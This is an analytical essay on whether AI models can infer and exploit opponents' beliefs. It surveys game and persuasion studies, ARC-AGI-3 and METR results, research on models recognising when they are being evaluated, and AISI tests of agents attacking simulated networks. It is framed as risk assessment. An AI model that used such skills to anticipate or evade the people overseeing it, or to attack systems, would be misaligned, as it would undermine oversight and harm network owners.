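Xie and colleagues had language models play 20 matches of 50 rounds against each of several small programs. Some programs followed simple habits, such as repeating whatever had just worked. Others modelled the language model, at different orders of reasoning. Because the researchers knew the programs' rules, they could calculate the probability of each action a program might choose in any round and, for the programs that modelled the other player, their predictions of the language model's choices. In ordinary play, the language model received only the history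 of choices and payoffs.

A player who flips a coin breaks even on average. Against an order-2 opponent, the version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in its network) lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider. The version with 72 billion lost 13.0 and 16.1, so it won only about 37 per cent of rounds as seeker and 34 per cent as hider. A player can lose that steadily only if its choices are predictable, and the larger model seems to have been easier to predict.

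More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, made the winning choice as hider in 48.4 per cent of rounds at low reasoning effort, 47.0 at medium and 47.7 at high. Google's Gemma 4 rose from 31 per cent to 48 when it reasoned before choosing, but that is still no better than chance, and the two runs differed in other ways. These findings on size and effort come from open models and may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

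Xie and colleagues also had models write down the opponent's apparent strategy, a forecast of its next action and the best reply before choosing. Against the order-2 opponent, this raised GPT-5.4's score by about 9 points per match as hider and made no clear difference as seeker. Against the program that repeats whatever worked, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. A model that writes down a forecast may not use it. When an untrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters played seeker, the action it listed as best was the right reply to its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 rounds.

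Training helped mainly against opponents similar to those used in training. After reinforcement learning, one model won 38.3 points per match as seeker against the program that repeats whatever worked, but roughly broke even against the order-2 opponent. Against GPT-5.4, it lost 8.6 points as seeker and 17.5 as hider.

The clearest results come from tests of GPT-5.4 on recorded matches, where its answers couldn't affect later rounds. When Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules the opponent used to update its beliefs, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of the opponent's next action almost perfectly, so it could do the arithmetic. They then withheld the rules and asked how likely the opponent thought it was that the other player would choose action 1. The average squared error of GPT-5.4's estimates was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for answering "50 per cent" every time.

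Finally, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief. Over 54 decisions from six matches, its choices agreed with the best available action 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent when it worked from its own estimate of that belief. Its choices were much worse when they supplied beliefs in shuffled order, so the improvement came from the beliefs being correct, not just from having a number. Six matches of a two-action game is a small test, but the improvement is large.

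Acting on an opponent's belief takes much less work than inferring it. In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker that is told what the hider expects it to do can simply do the opposite. To infer that expectation from play, the seeker has to work out what each possible kind of hider would expect by now, then judge which kind best explains the hider's choices so far.

Moore and colleagues found a similar gap in conversation, where the player can ask questions. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. In a scenario about AI policy, for instance, each proposal affected safety, the speed of development and public trust. The target was a program that gave some of these effects more weight than others and lacked four of the nine relevant facts. Revealing a certain two of the four would lead it to choose the persuader's favourite, but revealing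 all four would lead it to choose another proposal. The persuader had to work out the target's preferences and which facts it already had, then reveal only the facts that would produce the desired choice.

In one condition, the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge on the screen, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well. In the other, the persuader had to ask about them, and the program answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. There, o3 did no better than chance. People did moderately well in both conditions. o3 could have got the information it needed by asking, which suggests that its difficulty lay in planning to do so before trying to persuade.

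### Games between language models

A larger and messier contest gives some further evidence of the same split. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the players can talk before deciding whether to cooperate. In Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate find hidden words. In Secret Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden minority, who know one another, from what people say and how they vote.

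Models did much better as the mafia, who know who everyone is, than as the villagers, who have to work it out. One team's improvements raised its villagers' win rate from 16 per cent to 60 per cent, while its mafia players won between 88 and 96 per cent of the time. Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as the mafia, but the advantage of knowing who everyone is apparently outweighed this.

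The rankings are harder to interpret. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, which its team had trained on the games, came first in the unlimited-size division for the three games other than Secret Mafia, ahead of a GPT-5 agent that relied on prompting. Training may have taught the small model to read its opponents, but some of its advantage could have come from following the rules. In the final stage, 38.6 per cent of Codenames games contained an illegal clue, and half of the Secret Mafia games contained an error, such as an attempt to protect a player who was already out. An agent could therefore rise in the rankings by waiting for its opponents to make mistakes. In Colonel Blotto, a network about a thousandth of the size of the Qwen model won 78.4 per cent of its games, although language models had helped to train it.

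Giving a model a place to record its beliefs about other players didn't necessarily help. When one team added a component for memory and deduction to its Secret Mafia agent, the win rate fell from 25 per cent to 16.7 per cent. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design won 45 per cent of games. The model apparently had to learn how to use its notes. The Qwen model playing hide-and-seek had similarly not learned to act on its forecasts.

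### Keeping track of what someone doesn't know

To predict what other people will do, one often has to ignore information they don't have. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with a cooperative game about Schelling points. A Schelling point is a choice people can converge on without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station.

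In one example, two copies of the same model play a tailor and a surgeon. Each must choose a word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | The word suits both professions. |
| The tailor knows that the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, so the tailor should adapt. |
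| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It is the one word that doesn't depend on either profession. |

Rocca and colleagues ran 14 models through ten such scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time, usually because the better-informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew anything, nearly all the models failed unless they were prompted to consider what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded only 10 to 30 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt.

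Some of these failures came after correct reasoning. The model would state accurately what each player knew and then choose the wrong word anyway.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead should be discounted somewhat, because the same model wrote the scenarios and judged the players' reasoning. It also played with a copy of itself, which would tend to choose the same words. Most of the other models were fairly small open models. No people played the game, so nobody knows how often two humans would settle on "bicycle", and the low scores in that condition may partly reflect a debatable answer.

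### Persuasion without understanding the listener

Language models have become very persuasive, apparently without doing much to model the people they are persuading, even though persuasion seems like the task where this ought to matter most. A good salesman, for example, finds out what a customer wants before describing the car.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for positions on ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something non-political, ordinary members of the public shifted opinion by 4.7 points and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the policy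 questions themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

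Much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions came from speed and volume. In the first study, it wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. They had also instructed it to persuade by supplying information, and someone can supply relevant facts quickly without knowing much about the recipient. Speed doesn't explain everything, though, since a model working at human pace still matched debaters who had trained against it.

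After testing o3 on a perfectly rational program, Moore and colleagues asked people to play the target, first with assigned values and then with their own opinions. This time o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and clearly did so when it could see what the target knew and valued. It had been unable to find those things out from the program. People can respond to a well-worded argument or just be cooperative, whereas the program responded only to the right facts. Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't require planning around the listener's mental state.

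Success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a system can model an adversary. Persuasion is still useful to a system whose goal depends on getting something from people.

### Do these tests measure theory of mind?

Researchers haven't agreed on what they are testing for. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, describe a "ravine" between what scientists and engineers mean by the term. They also ask whether it matters for machines how the ability arises in people and animals. The Oxford psychologist Geoff Bird, one of the speakers, called on researchers to abandon inadequate tests. He argued that the core of theory of mind is an ability that an individual carries from one context to another. By that standard, a model that can explain Sally's mistake in many standard stories but fails when the box is made of glass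 has shown little.

Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind means linking cues to likely behaviour, as in "people look where they last saw it". Causal theory of mind means understanding beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour and being able to work out what would happen if they changed. They think o3 has the associative kind and people have the causal kind. Rocca and colleagues similarly suspect that familiar story patterns account for part of the earlier scores. Slater and colleagues are more cautious about their own task, because GPT-5's success rate is compatible both with planning around the characters' beliefs and with finding shortcuts.

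A failed test doesn't prove that a model can't infer what others believe and intend. In a pilot study, Slater and colleagues gave people a text version of their task, much like the one the models received, and the people did unexpectedly badly. The team suspected the unfamiliar format and built a version in which participants could drag characters around a map. Researchers don't often give models the same benefit of the doubt, though sometimes they should. In one test, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's exact rules. Only 23 of its 60 answers were valid under one limit on how much it could write, but all 60 were valid when the limit was four times higher. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

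I doubt that the name matters much for predicting how soon machines could model adversaries. A system with only associative skill could still be dangerous to people who behave as others did in its training data, but it would fail against a capable adversary, who would deliberately behave differently. As with the guard and the repaired camera, the important question is whether the system's forecasts change when the situation does. Xie and colleagues recommend games in which a player who tracks beliefs would act differently from one who follows simpler cues, though their own game doesn't always separate the two.

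### How fast the scores have risen

Language models' fastest recorded improvement is in planting false beliefs. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, succeeded on one of 440 tasks, while GPT-5, from August 2025, succeeded on 350. The difference in the models' size may account for much of this improvement, but it took only 17 months. Persuasion has also improved quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and that a system built for debating could not match professional debaters.

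There is no comparable sign of progress in inferring a hidden belief. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance in 2025-era tests of this, and the later GPT-5.4 did worse than giving the same answer every time. But the two models faced different tasks, and none of the studies here gave the same task to successive generations of leading models. The hide-and-seek results that found no gain from size or effort came from open models well behind the leading ones. These studies therefore don't show whether leading models are improving at it.

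The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and no study includes all four. None of the studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. This gap is fairly important because GPT-5.4 already chooses well once it has a correct belief. If a later model has learned to infer such beliefs reliably, it could be a much better opponent without having improved at anything else.

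## The other abilities a general agent needs

Besides anticipating what the guard will do, a burglar has to know what will happen if he cuts a cable, find his way around a building he has never seen, remember what he learned earlier in the week, and carry out a long plan without a serious mistake. Critics of machine learning have said for years that programs lack abilities like these, and some concluded that general agents must be far off.

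In *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023), one of the fuller arguments on this question, Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who writes about science and technology, put general AI that pursues its own goals more than ten years away. She thought that neither language models nor the other main lines of research were likely to provide an adequate model of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in how the agent understands the world. She expected any breakthrough to come from a few mavericks willing to work outside the mainstream for years, because the field rewarded everyone else for small improvements to existing networks. She later withdrew most of this. Other critics stressed memory, reliability or the ability to handle unfamiliar settings. Researchers have since measured some of these abilities much better than others.

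### Knowing what an action will cause

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, distinguishes between what we can learn by observing, what we would learn by acting, and what would have happened had we acted differently. He has long complained that deep learning is limited to observation.

The difference matters to the burglar. His notes show that when the yard lights are off, the guard patrols on only 18 per cent of nights. Should he cut the power to the lights? Suppose that, unknown to him, a supervisor visits on half of all nights. When the supervisor is there, the lights are on nine nights in ten and the guard patrols nine nights in ten. When he is away, each happens only one night in ten. Most dark nights are therefore nights without the supervisor:

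P(patrol | lights off) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

But cutting the power doesn't send the supervisor home. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks something the burglar brings about himself:

P(patrol | do(lights off)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The same notes would fit a warehouse whose guard simply dislikes walking in the dark, and cutting the power there would work. If the burglar never sees the supervisor, more watching won't tell him which warehouse he is in. He could find out by switching off the lights on a few nights and seeing what the guard does.

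*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* applies this reasoning to predicting what an agent will do. Behaviour alone doesn't determine what an agent believes and wants, so a record of its behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in a changed one. Adversaries change each other's environments all the time. Some philosophers consider the ability to model the consequences of possible actions central to agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, defines an agent, natural or artificial, as something that has this ability.

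Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has argued that a machine needs a model of the world that it can plan with, and that predicting text won't produce one. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One early reply to Constantin was that video games could give machines an easy way to practise intervening in a world and seeing what happens. Games have since provided the best evidence on whether machines can learn this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model, when given unfamiliar games, wrote down their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. That looks a lot like a causal model built by experiment, though the game worlds are small, fully visible and behave the same way every day.

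### Unfamiliar settings

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind those games, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence because a system can gain it through enough practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. An adversary needs to learn efficiently because its opponent will try to force it into situations it hasn't practised for.

In Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. They then rose quickly, first with programs that continued to learn while working on each puzzle and then with models that reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation,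 2026) reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. The sceptics who said that scaling up plain text predictors wouldn't be enough seem to have been right, but developers needed only a few years to add what was missing.

The foundation also came to distrust its own scores. It had kept the official puzzles secret, but a company can have a model invent, solve and check millions of similar puzzles, then train on the results. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed that the model used the correct code numbers for the puzzle colours, although nobody had supplied them. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material.

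ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that come with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player must work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a program pressing buttons at random for a million steps could not get past any level after the first. People can solve all of the games.

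The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with *L* levels of which the player completes the first *k*:

score = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ *l* / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ *l* , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ *l* · min(1.15, (*hₗ*/*aₗ*)²) / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ *l* )

Here *hₗ* is the number of actions in the human baseline for level *l*, and *aₗ* is the number the AI took. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. Suppose an AI completes only the first three levels, matching the human on levels one and three but taking twice as many actions on level two. It scores 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 = 4.5 points out of 21, or about 21 per cent.

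Because the formula squares the ratio, the score falls steeply as an AI takes more actions than a person. An AI that finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as a person would score about 0.5 per cent, while one that took 26 per cent more would score about 63 per cent. A very low score can therefore come from failing to finish levels or from finishing them inefficiently, and a steady gain in efficiency can look like a sudden improvement.

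The scores rose sharply on the 55 games that the foundation keeps for its own testing, with models connected to the games through its standard software (the "harness").

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the March 2026 release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

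In the spring, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, a personal blog post by ddxgz, expressed surprise at how low the scores were. About five months after the release, the best score was more than a hundred times higher. The comparison is imperfect because ARC Prize changed its default prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, which it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt explicitly invited models to carry information from one turn to the next, which may have helped later models. This can hardly explain most of the rise, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5 per cent.

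A higher figure for Astra, 99.9 per cent, also circulated widely, but it comes from a different harness that uses OpenAI's own system for managing a model's memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent from the standard harness. The fair comparison with Sol's score is Astra's 62.7 per cent.

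The foundation's paper had described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation as far beyond our reach. By September, ARC Prize was reporting that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, presumably in the 99.9 per cent run. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published. The foundation still doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and TNW quotes the foundation's co-founder, Mike Knoop, as saying that the evidence for this is lacking.

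An AI company could also invent thousands of practice games, just as it could invent grid puzzles, so ARC-AGI-3 may gradually lose its value as a test of how systems handle the unfamiliar. It is also a limited test of how well they model adversaries. Its games can include objects that seem to pursue goals, but nothing changes until the player acts, and no opponent studies the player and changes tactics in response.

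### Learning that persists after training

The connections in a language model's network normally stay fixed after training. Anything the model infers during a conversation is lost at the end unless other software saves it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that this was one reason to think general AI was about a decade away.

An agent that can't learn from its defeats will keep losing the same way, as KataGo did against the ring attack until its developer retrained it.

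The simplest remedy is to have the model take notes. *The marionette theater of AI*, by the literary scholar Ted Underwood, compares agents that do this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. These agents sometimes fail to write things down. A more thorough remedy is to keep adjusting the network while it works. The strongest small programs on the older ARC puzzles did this, learning from each puzzle's examples before answering. The winner of the 2025 competition used this method to score 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a network of only 4 billion parameters. The average person scores 60 per cent, but the result was respectable given the tight limits on computing.

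Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores give a rough idea of how much better memory helps. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model selected. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. The run with the second harness scored far higher and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. In cases that both runs solved, according to TNW, the better memory cut the text the model processed by 49 per cent and made it 3.66 times as fast.

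OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn was apparently a memory problem, which engineers fixed without changing the model.

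However, this memory lasted for only one game. These results don't show that Astra got better by playing earlier games, or that it could get to know a particular opponent over several months. Saved notes could in principle make both possible, but there is far less data on how well they work.

### Staying on course over long tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are too unreliable to trust with anything that matters. In a lecture at Hampshire College's *Artificial General Intelligence*, he recalled that people have been predicting since 1950 that AI is about 20 years away.

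Reliability matters more as a plan gets longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step plan and at least an 80 per cent chance of finishing a plan of 22 steps or fewer. At 99.9 per cent, those lengths rise to about 693 and 223 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete plans about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so an improvement that looks trivial on short tasks may matter a great deal on long ones. Real agents can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which further improves their chances.

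METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures this by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. If failures came at a constant rate, as in the calculation above, it would be just under a third as long.

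| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the January figures, the 50 per cent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that the stricter 80 per cent horizon was also rising quickly, doubling every 4.2 months.

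METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current task set has too few sufficiently long tasks. The last row of the table therefore gives only a lower limit, and METR has published no figure for Astra. It is unknown whether horizons have continued to double since the spring.

Reports from users fit the trend up to that point. In February 2026, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited better quality, persistence and coherence over long tasks. Results from Pokémon games show a similar improvement. If Anyone Builds It's *The Shallowness of Current AIs* mentions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in repetitive loops while trying to finish a Pokémon game. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. The setups differed, so this comparison isn't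 a measurement, but repetitive loops were the kind of failure that critics had in mind.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the contest. An attacker that can try a thousand locked doors at no risk can do a lot of harm even on tasks long enough that it fails nine times in ten. A burglar who goes to prison after one mistake needs a success rate closer to 99 per cent, and so does a guard who has to stop every intruder. Agents may therefore become reliable enough for attack well before they are reliable enough for defence.

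### Goals that survive a change of understanding

Constantin's third missing ability is to keep a goal when one's description of the world changes completely. A person who wants to protect her family still wants to after learning in a physics class that her family consists of atoms. Constantin doubted that anyone knew how to build a machine that could do this. She observed that a chess program trained on one format for recording positions generally can't use its skill when the same game appears in another.

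Some readers of the essay objected that a chess program's inability to read a picture of the board is easy to fix by attaching a vision program that turns the picture into the notation the chess program knows. Others answered that this proves the essay's point, because a human engineer has to recognise that the picture and the notation describe the same game. Readers also disagreed about how well people connect what they know in different areas. Learning quantum mechanics doesn't change anyone's taste in music, but losing a belief in God can change what a person lives for.

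An adversary will attack this weakness deliberately. Suppose a guard's job is to keep intruders out, and he thinks of intruders as people who climb fences. That idea leaves out a man in overalls with a convincing work order, and someone who unlocks the loading door over the internet. The guard has to revise his idea of an intruder without forgetting the purpose of his job. An opponent would instead like him to accept a new description of the situation, in which letting the man in counts as doing his job.

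Language models have clearly weakened the chess example, because they can read the same position as text, as a picture or in a newly invented notation. This shows that a skill can survive a change of format, but none of the tests described so far directly measures whether a goal can. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed acquiring goals among the new demands of the test, and a player has to work out what winning means and pursue it through levels that look different. But the game's definition of winning doesn't change, and nobody tries to mislead the player about it. Of all the abilities on the critics' lists, keeping a goal through such changes has the least evidence for or against it.

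### Knowledge of its own situation

Reasoning about an opponent who is also reasoning about you requires some knowledge of yourself. A burglar trying to avoid a guard has to consider what the guard can see of him, such as torchlight through a window or a car that looks out of place. For an AI system, this self-knowledge includes what it is, who is watching and whether its actions have real effects.

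Researchers have measured one part of this, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 50 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 and a human comparison group scored 92.

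Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits in 2025. That figure is probably a minimum, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

The ability to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones seems to grow smoothly with size, at least in smaller models. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for a pattern in each network's internal activity that separated the two kinds of prompt, and found that it became clearer with size along a regular curve. Such a pattern shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. The largest model studied is also probably well below the size of the leading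 models.

All three results are from 2025, and they concern something much narrower than a sense of self. A model can recognise test questions because they are oddly tidy, as a student recognises an exam question, without having any view about its own future.

### Why Constantin changed her mind

Around mid-2024, Constantin wrote in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by her earlier essay. Her argument had rested mostly on doubt that machine learning would acquire whatever makes human, or even animal, intelligence work. She now thought the industry would probably build minds as intelligent as ours sooner or later.

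Her reasons had more to do with having seriously underrated the industry than with any particular result. In 2023 she had expected nobody to spend much on robots that learn, because they cost more than conventional ones and chatbots offered easier money. Then Figure AI raised $675 million and Skild, another robotics company, reportedly raised close to $300 million. She had also assumed that leaving the dominant approach would end a researcher's career, so the unusual ideas she thought necessary would go unfunded. But people with unusual ideas were raising money quite easily, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build general AI.

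This came from a mistake about people and markets. Most people and institutions are short-sighted and set in their ways, and nuclear power shows that valuable technologies can stall. But when success would earn an enormous amount of money, the few who aren't short-sighted get funded and the rest fall behind. She had also believed that anyone perceptive enough to see what was missing would be too sensible to build it, until she met people who seemed perceptive and wanted to build it.

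None of this shows that the missing abilities had arrived, and she didn't claim that it did. She gave up the belief that they would stay missing for lack of trying. *Why I'm not worried about imminent doom*, another sceptic's post from 2023, argued that GPT-4 had no goals or internal state and that a breakthrough or two would have to come first. The same reply applies here, because a need for breakthroughs is reassuring only if they are unlikely to come soon, and models that reason before answering arrived the following year.

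Constantin kept two of her doubts. She still thought that mastering the physical world requires experimenting on it, and was willing to bet that no drug would reach clinical trials without laboratory tests. She also still thought there was something special about agency, though she admitted she didn't fully understand it. Humans and other mammals clearly have it, and it may involve awareness of one's own existence. She thought an AI would need agency before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources, and she didn't think any model of the time had it.

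Later models pursue assigned goals for hours, which partly answers her, though working hard at a task somebody has set is different from looking after oneself. But an adversary may not need that deeper kind of agency. If a thief tells a program to break into a warehouse and it persists until it succeeds, it is as much of a problem for the guard as a program acting for itself.

### The gaps that nobody measures

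This section gives numbers only for things that somebody has found a way to measure. In early 2025 a programmer used this fact to argue against a forecast that AI would soon make AI research several times faster. The forecast started from scores on a set of research-engineering tasks, listed the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as longer projects and slower feedback, and estimated how long each gap would take to close.

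He answered that this method was biased towards early dates. Companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so scores rise faster than the underlying skill. The skills people can measure are also the ones that give quick, clear feedback, so they would improve faster anyway. Skills that nobody can measure will tend to lag by an unknown amount. He wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat him in a coding competition but couldn't do his job for an hour. His guesses at what it lacked included "taste" and "agency", but he found it hard to say, and someone would have turned anything he could define precisely into a benchmark.

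The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a related reason for caution in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, so an exam can indicate how well someone will do a job, but this often isn't true of AI systems. She describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems and several models did much worse.

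The forecasters replied with a question. Is the missing quality something a system either has or lacks, or does it come in degrees? If it comes in degrees, then perhaps it has been improving all along, and the critic should say how one could tell. They also pointed to the record: experts had repeatedly named something that language models could never do, and models had done it a year or two later. The critics' side was unimpressed by this record. Search engines were also a huge leap in what computers could do, and anyone who had extrapolated from them to general intelligence would have been wrong. A run of surprises shows that confident denials are unsafe, but it doesn't provide a date. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the exchange, thinks that general intelligence needs a different kind of algorithm altogether.)

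Since then, the gap the programmer complained about has narrowed, and people have noticed this in their work as well as in test scores, as Karpathy's remark about coding agents shows. Carrigan's *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* quotes a user of Anthropic's Mythos model who describes himself as closer to a patron than a craftsman: "I no longer steer; I commission." This is some evidence that unmeasured qualities improve along with measured ones, but it comes mostly from programming and writing, and code is unusually easy to check. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field when they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. If so, one would expect unmeasured gaps to close first in coding.

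ARC-AGI-3 supports both sides. Before March 2026, users could see that models were bad at exploring an unfamiliar world, but there was no standard score for it. Once the foundation introduced one, the gap nearly closed within six months, which counts against the idea that deficiencies people notice but don't measure are especially deep. But this progress came after companies had a score to raise, as the programmer would have predicted.

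Progress in adversarial modelling depends a lot on how quickly a system finds out whether it was right. Someone breaking into a computer network usually knows at once whether a password works, and a company can simulate millions of attempts, but a negotiator who suspects a rival of bluffing may never find out. Inferring an opponent's hidden belief, which GPT-5.4 did poorly in the results described earlier, is a skill of this second kind, and researchers could score it only because they had written the opponent themselves. If the programmer's argument is even partly right, machines will become very good at attacking computer systems well before they can reliably read a person who is hiding something.

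## What AI agents have done against real systems and people

There is strong evidence that AI agents have the technical skill to break into computer networks, and in July 2026 several hundred of them broke into a real company's. There is also good evidence that they can organise themselves in large groups, which takes some idea of what other agents know and will do. But a successful break-in, like a win in a game, is weak evidence that the intruder could anticipate an opponent. Evidence that agents can anticipate a human opponent is thin, partly because so few of their opponents have had the chance to respond.

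### A network with nobody on guard

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether models could carry out a long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

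In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

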